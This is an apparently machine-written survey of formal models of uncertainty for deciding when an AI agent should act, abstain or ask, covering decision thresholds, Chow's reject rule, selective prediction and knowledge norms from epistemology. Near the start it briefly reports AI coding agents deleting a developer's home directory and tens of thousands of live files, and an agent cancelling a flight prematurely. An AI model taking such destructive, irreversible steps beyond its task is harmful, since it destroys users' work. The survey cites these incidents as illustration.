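# Formal models of uncertainty for deciding when an AI system is justified in acting

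## The choice to act, abstain or ask, and the kinds of uncertainty behind it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking steps outside the conversation, such as running commands, editing records, sending messages or paying bills. Some of these steps are irreversible, and before almost any step the agent's evidence leaves some uncertainty. The agent can act on the evidence it has. It can *abstain* by taking the default option, which leaves things as they are. Or it can *ask*, which means spending time, effort or money to get information or a decision from a person or another source before acting.

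An *acting rule* is a function that takes the agent's uncertainty state and the stakes, and returns act, abstain or ask. The *uncertainty state* is the formal object that represents what the agent's evidence does and does not settle. It may be a single number, such as 0.97. It may also include the amount of evidence behind that number, or several numbers that conflict. People who propose acting rules disagree mainly about how much of this information a rule needs.

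Suppose a software agent tidying a file server finds a directory that, as far as it can tell, nobody uses. It may delete the directory, leave it alone, or ask the owner. A correct deletion is worth +1, a wrong one −19, and leaving the directory alone 0. Asking carries a penalty that depends on whom the agent has to interrupt.

These lopsided payoffs occur in practice. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, describes a developer who wanted a script to clear out temporary folders left behind by coding agents. During a test, the script correctly flagged his home directory as protected, but the test's clean-up step then reused the same variable name and deleted it. He recovered most of the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a worse case, based on a Reddit post that has since been removed, in which an agent clearing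 a test folder followed links to live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. Neither account involves an agent weighing a probability and getting unlucky, so they support only the claim that the payoffs are lopsided, since a deletion frees some disk space but can destroy somebody's work.

### How a rule weighs the options

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built an acting rule for tool-using agents and trained it on outcomes that agents normally never see, those of the options they did not take. They copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted option for one turn, let the same unmodified agent finish the job, and recorded what happened. The options were to ask the user, to search for information, to make a change that the agent can reverse, and to make one that it cannot. Each gets the score

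$$Q = p_{\text{success}} - \lambda c - \eta\, p_{\text{critical}},$$

where $p_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that the task succeeds, $c$ is the expected cost of the interaction, and $p_{\text{critical}}$ is the probability that the agent makes an irreversible change without the required authorization. The weights λ and η set how much cost and danger count. The rule picks the option with the highest predicted score, and it raised the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.0575 with a small agent.

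Searching and asking the user both count as asking in the sense above, and none of the four options is to do nothing. More importantly, each input to the formula is a single number, so a success probability of 0.97 has the same effect whether it is based on a thousand cases or none.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers and robots, lists four factors in deciding whether to ask before acting: the resources another observation would take, the chance that it would resolve the doubt, how reversible the proposed action is, and what happens if the decision is wrong. Asking is not worthwhile if no answer could change the decision. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes a framework in which the agent asks the user when the goal is ambiguous and looks for evidence about the world when the goal is clear but the facts are not. In the directory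 example, the agent would ask the owner whether "clean up" was meant to include old projects, but would check for itself whether any program has opened the files this month.

Some reasons to ask are not part of the agent's uncertainty state. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say an agent should pause whenever its next step is "not yet justified", and they name three gaps that should trigger the pause: the agent lacks an input that the operation requires, cannot confirm the current state of things, or has no approval for a step that commits somebody to something. An agent without approval to delete the files in a directory should not delete them, even if it is certain that the directory is unused.

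Terminology varies in this literature, and "abstain" causes the most confusion. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a request for clarification as a form of abstention. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choice scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models available in spring 2026 scored 59.5%. One recurring failure was to cancel a flight before discovering that the rebooking instructions made no sense. Grouping asking with abstaining does little harm when measuring restraint, but a rule for acting should separate them, because abstaining gives up the possible gain, while asking takes time or effort but keeps the gain possible.

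### Three things "justified" can mean

If the agent deletes the directory and nobody ever misses it, the deletion was justified in the outcome sense, meaning that it turned out well. Many benchmarks for agents measure only this. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of AgentBench, whose database tasks compare the final state of a table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number therefore gets the same score as one that looked it up.

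People also tend to rate the same decision higher when it ends well than when it ends badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, each with its result, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 participants.

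An agent that has yet to decide cannot use the outcome sense, because it does not know the outcome. In a second sense, an action is justified if it was reasonable on the evidence. McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, borrow a case in which all of a doctor's evidence indicates that drug A will cure her patient, but it will actually kill him. Giving him the drug is reasonable even though the outcome is terrible.

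The reasonable action is not always the one most likely to turn out best. *Do the Right Thing* (Mason, 2017) retells a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a physician has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three. An agent that leaves a probably unused directory alone is in a milder version of her position. It is probably passing up the better outcome, but that alone does not make its choice a mistake.

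Being reasonable on the evidence is a stronger requirement than being "Bayes optimal", which means minimizing expected loss under the agent's own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) stress in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that Bayes optimality is a subjective standard, which implies nothing about how well those probabilities match reality. An agent could assign a probability of 0.97 without any evidence and then choose the Bayes-optimal action given that number, but its choice would not be reasonable on the evidence.

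An action is justified in the third sense, the record sense, if the conclusion behind it came from a procedure that is usually right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the corresponding view of belief to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. On this view, a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields a high proportion of truths. Two well-known objections describe cases where the record sense and the evidence sense disagree. Norman, an imaginary clairvoyant, has a perfectly reliable power but no reason to think he has it. When a belief about the President's whereabouts comes to him through this power, it seems unjustified despite the power's excellent record. The opposite is true of people deceived by a demon who fakes all their perceptions. Their beliefs are nearly all false, yet they have the same sensory evidence that anybody has.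 On the file server, a model whose outputs happen to be accurate for unfamiliar directories, though nobody has checked, resembles Norman. An agent that carefully reads access logs after somebody has tampered with them resembles the demon's victims.

Engineers mostly work with the record sense, which they measure by calibration, coverage and selective risk. A system has good *calibration* if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which it acts or answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. If an agent looks at 1,000 directories, deletes 600 and is wrong about 12 of the 600, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 2%. A system that declines its least certain cases reduces its coverage but can lower its selective risk. Researchers study this tradeoff under the name *selective prediction*.

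Estimates can be well calibrated across a large group of cases but wrong for the smaller groups within it. Suppose 1,000 directories are each given a 0.97 probability of being unused, and 970 turn out to be unused. The estimates are perfectly calibrated at that value. But if 900 of the directories are log folders, of which 891 (99%) were unused, and 100 are database folders, of which 79 (79%) were unused, then the estimate was too low for the log folders and too high for the database folders.

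### Uncertainty that more evidence could remove

*Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even when the true probabilities are known, while *epistemic uncertainty* could be removed by more evidence or a better model. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes for a case would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes remained possible. If 3% of directories that look like this one are in use, and nothing the agent can observe tells them apart, its uncertainty about whether this one is in use is aleatoric. Doubt about whether the figure is really 3% or nearer 10% is epistemic.

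Whether uncertainty counts as chance depends largely on what the agent can observe. If the agent can read the access logs, for example, some of what looked like chance becomes something it could have found out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is a standard case of chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state, so the label depends on the model used to analyse it. Being able to ask questions also changes which uncertainty is reducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, observe that an ambiguous request leaves a system with uncertainty that looks irreducible until it can ask the user a question.

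Even when uncertainty is epistemic, more evidence reduces it only if that evidence bears on the question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction in which a hidden switch has two settings. In one region, where all the training data come from, every label is a fair coin flip whatever the setting. In the other region, where the system has to predict a label, the label equals the setting. A million more training examples leave the prediction at fifty-fifty, while a single observation from the second region settles it. The construction is extreme, since real data usually carry some information about the question. But Young also shows that when only a small share of the data comes from the informative region, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. An agent that has seen only log folders may learn less from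 another thousand of them than from one message to the owner of the database.

Two formal objects can represent more of this uncertainty than a single probability does. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. For a coin of unknown bias, it might put half its weight on a 30% chance of heads and half on 70%. A *credal set* is an unweighted set of probability distributions, none of which the evidence singles out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion, though the committee as a whole has no single opinion. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that declining to name one number can be the result of clear judgment, because on some evidence any particular number would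 be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

Richer objects do not end the arguments over what to measure. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed the chance of some event down to exactly 0 or exactly 1 and cannot tell which. Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among the remaining candidates call this the maximum, since the two could not disagree more. Those who count the candidates call it close to the minimum, since only two are left. A third group looks at how near the case lies to the training data and cannot answer until someone supplies that distance. (Information theory offers a formula for splitting total uncertainty into the two kinds, and its meaning is in dispute as well.)

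All of this describes uncertainty from outside the agent. The agent also needs *self-assessment*, its own judgment of whether one of its conclusions is justified. That judgment can be wrong whether or not the conclusion is wrong. A language model's reported confidence can also differ from the uncertainty in its predictions, and *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* bases its taxonomy on this distinction.

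### Four directories with the same number

In the file server example, the agent comes to four directories. It estimates that each has about a 0.97 probability of being unused.

- **A.** Of 1,000 comparable directories, 970 were unused.
- **B.** Of 30 comparable directories, 29 were unused.
- **C.** Two equally credible estimators disagree: one gives 0.999, the other 0.941.
- **D.** A trained model outputs 0.97 for a directory unlike any it has met.

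The payoffs in all four cases are +1, −19 and 0, so the probability must exceed 0.95 for deletion to have a positive expected payoff, and 0.97 does. The cases differ in the basis for that probability. A and B rest on the same kind of evidence, but in very different amounts. In C, 0.97 is an average that neither estimator gave, and it is debatable whether their being "equally credible" justifies averaging their estimates. In D, the model may have a good record, but that record comes from other directories.

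Each formal model leads to a different conclusion about whether the agent is equally justified in deleting all four. The models represent the agent's uncertainty as a single probability, a set of hypotheses that must agree before the agent acts, a distribution over probabilities, or a set of probabilities.

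## What philosophers require before a belief may be acted on

An agent that estimates a 0.97 probability that a directory is unused can use that number in the rest of its planning. It can also note "this directory is unused" and plan as though that were settled, ignoring the 3% chance that the directory is in use. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, disagree about when a person may treat a claim as settled in this way. Some think a high probability is enough. Others think the person must be justified in believing the claim, or must know it.

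### High probability, and high probability that holds up

The most permissive answer builds on the *Lockean thesis*, which holds that someone believes a claim, or ought to, exactly when her *credence* in it (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) exceeds some threshold t below 1. A rule for acting based on this thesis treats a claim p as settled when P(p) > t.

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* lists two known drawbacks: a person can believe two claims without believing their conjunction, and her beliefs can contradict one another. Both occur in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, one winner and t = 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.9999 probability of losing, so the agent believes that each one will lose. It also believes that some ticket will win, so its beliefs cannot all be true. It believes that each of the first 100 tickets will lose, but not that all 100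 will, because the probability of that is only 0.99. On the file server, an agent that marks 100 directories "unused", each with probability 0.97, should expect about three marks to be wrong. If the errors are independent, a plan that relies on all 100 marks has a 95% chance of relying on at least one wrong mark.

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, keeps the threshold but restricts which thresholds an agent may use. He calls a set of possibilities X *stable* at level r if

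$$P(X \mid Y) > r \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ that overlaps } X \text{ and has positive probability.}$$

If a set X is stable with r = 1/2, X stays more likely than not whatever the agent learns, unless that rules X out. Leitgeb proves that if an agent believes exactly what follows from one stable set X, its beliefs are logically closed and are exactly the propositions with probability at least P(X).

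Suppose the agent distinguishes four possibilities for a directory: nobody has opened it for years (0.60), only the nightly backup opens it (0.35), somebody is using it (0.03), or it belongs to a project that closed last week and nobody needs it (0.02). The probability that it is unused is 0.97. A set of possibilities passes the test for stability at 1/2 if its least likely member is more probable than everything outside the set combined. The set of the first two possibilities passes, because 0.35 is more than 0.05. The set of all three unused possibilities fails, because 0.02 is less than 0.03. If the agent learned that the directory was either in use or part of the closed project, the probability that it was unused would fall to 0.02/0.05, or 0.40.

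The agent may still believe that the directory is unused, since this follows from the stable pair, which has a probability of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, its beliefs are coherent. If it raises the threshold to 0.96, it still believes that the directory is unused (0.97) and that the directory is not part of the closed project (0.98), but it no longer believes the conjunction (0.95). The slightly stricter threshold therefore makes its beliefs less coherent, and the agent can only find this out by looking at the whole distribution.

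In a fair lottery, no set of tickets short of all of them is stable, so the agent may believe only that some ticket will win. Leitgeb thinks this caution is right, because the probabilities give the agent so little guidance about what to believe. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. If it distinguishes only "my ticket wins" from "my ticket loses", then "my ticket loses" is stable, with a probability of 0.9999. The same applies to a directory that the agent knows only as one of 100 lookalikes, three of which are in use. If the agent treats each lookalike as a separate possibility, as in the lottery, it may not believe that its directory is unused, but it may if it distinguishes only "used" from "unused". Leitgeb defines his theory relative to the propositions that interest the agent at the time, so someone has to choose those propositions before the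 theory can be applied. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, rejects the idea that rational belief is stably high credence.

### The lottery ticket and the knowledge norm

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, use a lottery to argue for a much stricter criterion. Somebody offers you one cent for a ticket that cost a dollar, in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. You reason that the ticket will lose, so keeping it gets you nothing and selling it gets you a cent, and you conclude that you should sell. Hawthorne and Stanley call this reasoning absurd, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose, and they explain this by saying that you do not *know* that it will.

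This version of the case has a simpler explanation. A 1-in-10,000 chance of $5,000 is worth 50 cents, so anyone who keeps the probability of losing at 0.9999 instead of rounding it up to 1 will refuse the offer. But in another version from Hawthorne and Stanley, the buyer offers $5 for a ticket with an expected return of $2. You should sell, yet "I will lose" still seems a bad reason for selling. Relying on that reason doesn't change what an acting rule returns in a single decision, but it matters if the agent keeps the premise and uses it again when the payoffs have changed.

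"Knowledge and Action", by John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, proposes a *knowledge norm*, under which someone may treat a proposition p as a reason for acting only if she knows that p. Knowing p is also enough when the choice depends on p, meaning that the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. For example, if p is "nobody uses this directory", the choice of whether to delete the directory depends on p, because deleting it is best if p is true and leaving it alone is best if p is false.

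Much of Hawthorne and Stanley's evidence comes from how people criticize each other. If Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend Sarah down the wrong street, Sarah can complain that Hannah did not know it was there. Similarly, a sous-chef who is told to take a cake out of the oven if it is done makes a mistake by taking it out without knowing whether it is done, even if the cake turns out to be perfect. "Delete the directory if it is unused" is an instruction of the same form. However, Hawthorne and Stanley are wary of extending this reasoning to machines. They note that people can predict the behavior of ordinary artifacts by ascribing partial beliefs and desires to them, but deny that this justifies saying that artifacts have reasons for acting.

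Hawthorne and Stanley combine the knowledge norm with expected utility. On their view, what it is rational to do depends on probabilities and payoffs. Everything the person knows sets the probabilities, and whatever she knows gets probability 1. In a rule for when an AI system may act, the norm would determine which claims count as settled in the calculation. Every other claim would have to be included with its probability.

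### Acting without knowing how things will turn out

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the knowledge norm because people constantly make reasonable bets on things they do not know. When we decide, we often do not know which option is best and can only pick one with a reasonably high chance of success and relatively few drawbacks. Someone at a fork in the road who thinks the restaurant is probably to the left, and who has no map or phone, should go left.

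Hawthorne and Stanley argue that a woman who doesn't know which fork leads to a restaurant can still act on something she knows, that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. She might give the left fork a probability of 0.6 because three of the five people she asked pointed left, and she could equally well cite that fact as her reason. They also distinguish knowing that rain is likely from knowing that it will rain. In their example, someone who believes that rain is likely takes an umbrella on his walk, while someone who believes that it will rain stays at home.

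Critics reply that people are often unaware of the probabilities they act on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* observes that a person may have a credence of 0.7 in rain without being able to tell that it is 0.7. Hawthorne and Stanley consider someone who grabs an umbrella as she rushes out, before she has had time to learn the chance of rain. They say she breaks the norm but has an understandable reason for doing so.

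In *Epistemology Formalized*, Moss (2013) argues that a credence can itself be knowledge, just as a full belief can, even if the person knows nothing about her own credences. In a later book, Moss (2018) gives the example of a 0.4 credence that it is raining outside. Someone can have this knowledge without knowing any proposition about chances, because what she knows is a probabilistic content. Moss also holds that credences can fall short of knowledge in cases analogous to those where a justified true belief does.

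An agent following her version of the norm may delete the directory if its 0.97 credence that the directory is unused amounts to knowledge and is high enough for the payoffs. The agent does not need to know that the directory is unused, but it must have reached its credence in the right way. A model that outputs 0.97 for an unfamiliar directory, and happens to be right, probably does not qualify.

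### Justified, true and lucky

A person can have good reasons for a true belief and still not have knowledge. Edmund Gettier made this point famous in 1963, and philosophers call such examples *Gettier cases*. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) retells one that goes back to Bertrand Russell. You look at a clock that reads 8:14, and it is 8:14, but the clock has stopped. The reading is good evidence, but your belief is true only because you happened to look at the right minute.

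Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, uses a Gettier case against the knowledge norm. A woman has arranged to meet her partner for lunch at 1:00. Just before leaving the office at noon, she checks the railway's website, which lists an express at 12:20. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced every timetable with last season's. Both seasons have an express at 12:20, so she arrives on time. She did not know that the express would run at 12:20, but Brown thinks it was entirely appropriate for her to rely on it. Her partner would not criticize her for leaving so late, even after hearing about the hacker.

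If Brown is right, a justified belief is sometimes enough to act on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ram Neta also thinks that people may act on justified beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and Mikkel Gerken argues that justification or warrant, rather than knowledge, is the standard for reasoning about what to do and what to believe. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath also question whether knowledge is necessary. An acting rule based on justification would require the agent's evidence to justify believing p, whether or not p is true.

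Hawthorne and Stanley reply that people in such cases break the norm but have an excuse. They also describe a case in which this excuse seems inadequate. Hannah's husband Mordechai goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries. When he returns from captivity, he can fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing. Brown rejects the excuse reply, using a case in which someone fails to act. A man finds a shopping list with potatoes on it, ignores it, and comes home with only beer. His children wrote the list as a game, although the family really is out of potatoes. It would be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying he had only a justified belief, not knowledge, that they needed potatoes.

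Brown's cases seem stronger if the rule is meant to guide someone who has yet to decide. The commuter could not have told that the timetable was out of date, so a rule that depended on whether it was current would not have helped her. Mordechai's complaint may show only that remarrying requires better evidence than a spouse's long absence, which a defender of justified belief as the standard can accept.

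### A classifier that is right for the wrong reason

The luck matters more when the same method makes many decisions. Drawing on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, Vandenburgh describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The negative examples come from one public dataset and the positive examples from another. The model does extremely well in testing, partly because it has learned to tell the two datasets apart by irrelevant features such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. It does less well in a new setting.

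Vandenburgh distinguishes the x-ray model from the stopped clock. Reading a clock is a good method that happened to fail with one clock, whereas the x-ray model relies on luck every time it runs, because its output partly depends on how somebody positioned the patient. He therefore thinks the model may be closer to a case about statistical evidence. Suppose a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Guessing Blue Bus would be right 80% of the time, but the market share has no direct connection to this crash, and it seems wrong to hold the company liable on that basis. A medical classifier can also get high accuracy without using any evidence about the individual patient. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time.

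Vandenburgh argues that these models lack *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all the nearby possible worlds where the person still holds it. Testing a classifier for safety means changing irrelevant features of the input, such as the patient's position or the hospital's x-ray machine, and checking whether its answer is still correct. An agent that infers from a folder's name that the folder is unused could run a similar check by renaming a copy.

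People who judge models only by their reliability can answer that a strange feature matters only if it makes the model less accurate in practice. That is fair as long as somebody keeps measuring accuracy where the model is used and conditions there stay the same. Test data drawn from the same two datasets cannot reveal the problem, however many x-rays there are. Before the hospital discovered the model's shortcut, it was like Brown's commuter, with good evidence and no reason to suspect a problem. After the discovery, the model's old accuracy figures no longer justify relying on it in a new setting, so even the weaker norm of justified belief counts against using it there without further testing.

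### The surgeon and the stakes

Brown also argues that knowing something is not always enough to justify acting on it. In Brown's example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove his diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anesthetic, a student sees the surgeon reading the patient's records and asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse says that of course she does, but that she should not operate before checking, because of the harm she would do by removing the wrong one.

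If the nurse is right, someone can know p and still have to ask before acting on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a conflicting principle to Fantl and McGrath, that a person who knows p may properly stop inquiring into it. Defenders of such principles can reply that the surgeon does not know p, because so much depends on her being right. On this view, called *pragmatic encroachment* or *subject-sensitive invariantism*, two people can have the same evidence while only the one with less at stake has knowledge.

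In Fantl and McGrath's version, someone knows p only if her rational preferences among her options are the same as they would be if she took p for granted. At the original payoffs of +1 and −19, an agent that assigns probability 0.97 to the directory being unused prefers to delete it with or without taking that for granted, so it passes this test. If the payoff for a wrong deletion is −99 instead, the probability must be above 0.99 to justify deletion, so the agent prefers to leave the directory alone. It would still prefer deletion if it took for granted that the directory is unused. It therefore fails the test and does not know that the directory is unused, although its evidence has not changed.

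Hawthorne and Stanley accept the principle but think Fantl and McGrath explain it backwards. In their view, a lack of knowledge explains why someone should not act on p, and the irrationality of acting on p does not explain the lack of knowledge. They also object that the test can let a person know each of two claims but not their conjunction. Suppose two laws may be in force, each carrying a £10 fine for the same act. She is 90% confident of each law and 80% confident of both, and the act is worth £19 to her (they leave this figure open). Her expected fines are £18, or about £18.89 if she takes either law for granted, so she prefers to go ahead in both cases. If she takes both laws for granted, the fines rise to £20 and she prefers not to. She can therefore pass the test for each law but fail it for the two together, even if she has correctly deduced that both are in force.

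Hawthorne and Stanley's appeal to stakes does not explain every problem case. Brown imagines that Liz, who knows she was born in England, can take a bet that pays a million-millionth of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she was not. Little is at stake, but the bet still seems irrational. Hawthorne and Stanley admit that their appeal does not help here, and suggest that taking such a bet might be correct and yet reveal a bad trait, a readiness to bet in similar situations where one only seems to know. Brown replies that if those situations could easily arise, Liz does not know where she was born, and if they could not, the trait will rarely cost her anything.

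Brown proposes that the stakes don't affect whether a person knows something, but do affect how strong her evidence has to be before she acts on it. Sometimes knowledge is enough, sometimes less will do, and sometimes she needs more. Contextualists hold that the stakes that matter are those of whoever is talking about knowledge. Fantl and McGrath, in *Critical Study of John Hawthorne, Knowledge and Lotteries*, contrast this with Hawthorne's and Stanley's focus on the person whose knowledge is in question. Moss's knowledge norm for action also doesn't make knowledge depend on anyone's interests.

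Brown's view and pragmatic encroachment both imply that the surgeon should check the records, but the choice between them affects what an agent can safely store. Suppose an agent decides that it knows a directory is unused, reversibly compresses the files, and saves the note "known to be unused". Under pragmatic encroachment, knowledge depends on the stakes, so the note may become false when the agent considers deleting the files, even if the directory and the evidence are unchanged. On Brown's view the note can stay true, but it does not settle whether the agent may delete the files. On either view, the agent should save its evidence and check it again against the new payoffs. Brown's view is easier to build into a rule for acting, because the uncertainty state stays the same when the stakes change.

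### What a probability leaves out

Each criterion needs some information that the probability of p does not contain.

| Criterion | Condition for acting | What it needs besides P(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean thesis | P(p) is above t | A threshold suited to the context |
| Stability (Leitgeb) | p follows from a stable set | A list of possibilities, with a probability for each |
| Justified belief | The evidence justifies believing p | The evidence, and a standard for judging it |
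| Knowledge norm (Hawthorne and Stanley) | The agent knows p, or knows that p is likely enough | Whether what it relies on is true, and whether it could easily have been wrong |
| Probabilistic knowledge (Moss) | The credence is knowledge and is high enough | How the agent arrived at the credence |
| Varying standard (Brown) | The evidence is strong enough for this decision | The strength of the evidence, and the standard that the decision calls for |

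An agent cannot simply look up whether p is true. If it could, it would not need a rule for when to act on p. The knowledge norm therefore works better as a standard for judging an agent's decisions afterwards than as a condition the agent can check beforehand. The agent can still check some of what knowledge requires, for instance by testing whether its conclusion stays the same when the input changes slightly.

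The knowledge norm separates some of the four directories that share a probability of 0.97, but not others. The 1,000 comparable cases behind directory A are statistical evidence of the Blue Bus kind, so the agent probably does not know that A is unused. But it can know that A is 97% likely to be unused, which is enough for deletion at the original payoffs. The agent does not know from the model's output how likely D, the unfamiliar directory, is to be unused. Whether it knows a probability for C depends on whether it may average the two conflicting estimates. B rests on only 30 comparable directories, but Hawthorne and Stanley accept a probability of 0.6 based on the answers of five passers-by, so 30 cases should be enough by their standard, and their norm gives the agent no reason to treat B more cautiously than A.

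## Acting when one probability passes a threshold

The simplest way to represent an agent's uncertainty is with a single number, the probability p that the action is right. The payoffs determine how high p has to be. Suppose a correct action gains g, a wrong one loses l, and leaving things alone pays 0. The expected payoff of acting is

$$pg - (1-p)l,$$

which is above 0 exactly when

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

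In the directory example, g is 1 and l is 19, so the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95, and the expected payoff of deleting is 20p − 19. Each of the four directories has a probability of about 0.97, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.40, so the agent should delete all four.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of l to g. It is 0.5 if the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a success, and it rises toward 1 as the loss grows relative to the gain. The formula also gives the largest ratio at which a given probability justifies acting, which helps when nobody can estimate the loss exactly. A probability of 0.97 justifies deletion as long as the loss from a wrong deletion is less than 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times the gain from a correct one.

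Passing the threshold doesn't show how easily slightly different data would change the decision. For directory A, 970 of 1,000 comparable directories were unused, and the agent would delete A unless at least 20 more had been in use. For directory B, 29 of 30 were unused. If one more had been in use, the estimate would drop to 28/30, or 0.933, and the agent would not delete B.

### Chow's reject rule

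This rule comes from early work on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine that can reject a worn or noisy character instead of naming it. He assigned a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Under what is now called *Chow's rule*, the machine rejects a character if its most likely reading is not probable enough.

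*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to the ratio

$$\frac{\text{cost of rejecting} - \text{cost of being right}}{\text{cost of being wrong} - \text{cost of being right}}.$$

In the directory example, the loss is 0 for rejecting, −1 for being right and 19 for being wrong, so the ratio is 1/20. This is the highest chance of error at which deleting is, on average, no worse than rejecting.

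Chow also considered a machine that may reject only a given share of its inputs and should make as few errors as possible on the rest. This version suits the cases described in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), where nobody can say how bad an abstention is but there is a limit on how fast people can process the rejected inputs. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection, and selective prediction grew out of this work.

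Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three versions of the problem. A designer can set a penalty for rejecting, cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. They proved that if the true probabilities are known, the same kind of system is best for all three. It accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a cutoff, rejects those above it, and may have to accept or reject at random those exactly at the cutoff.

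However, the cutoffs can be very different. Of the 1,000 directories from earlier, 900 are log folders with a 1% chance of being in use and 100 are database folders with a 21% chance. Suppose the agent knows these figures, and its operator tells it to delete as many directories as possible while keeping its error rate at or below 5%. It should delete all 1,000, because the low-risk log folders bring the overall error rate down to 3%. But deleting a database folder has an expected payoff of −3.20, so deleting everything earns an expected 400, while deleting only the log folders earns 720. An operator who wants the agent to weigh each deletion by its payoff should therefore state the payoffs, not a maximum error rate.

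Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* says is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in estimating them can make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Estimation errors that cancel out on average can still cause losses. Suppose 1,000 directories each have a 0.94 chance of being unused, but the agent's estimator gives 0.97 for a random half of them and 0.91 for the other half. The average estimate is right, but the agent deletes only the 500 directories whose probability it has overestimated. It expects to gain 0.40 from each deletion but loses 0.20 on average.

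The agent doesn't need an accurate probability everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. In the directory example, the agent can confuse 0.96 with 0.99 without harm, but confusing 0.94 with 0.96 would change its decision.

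### Plotting selective risk against coverage

Each threshold setting gives a selective system a coverage and a selective risk. To see the whole tradeoff, researchers sort the test cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, and compute the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on up to the full set. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. If the confidence scores are informative, the curve tends to rise from left to right, because the system errs more often on cases it is less sure of.

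The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, or AURC. For N test cases, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)},$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the i most confident cases. Lower is better. Franc and colleagues show that AURC is the selective risk to expect if somebody picks the required coverage at random. An agent with known payoffs is not in that position, since the payoffs fix its threshold.

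In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. With 20 test cases, an error on the most confident case counts in all 20 error rates, including the first, where it makes the rate 100%. An error on the least confident case counts only in the last rate, where it adds 5%. The most confident error therefore adds about 72 times as much to AURC as the least confident one. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of cases instead of the number accepted. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AUGRC, gives the most confident error only 20 times the weight of the least confident one.

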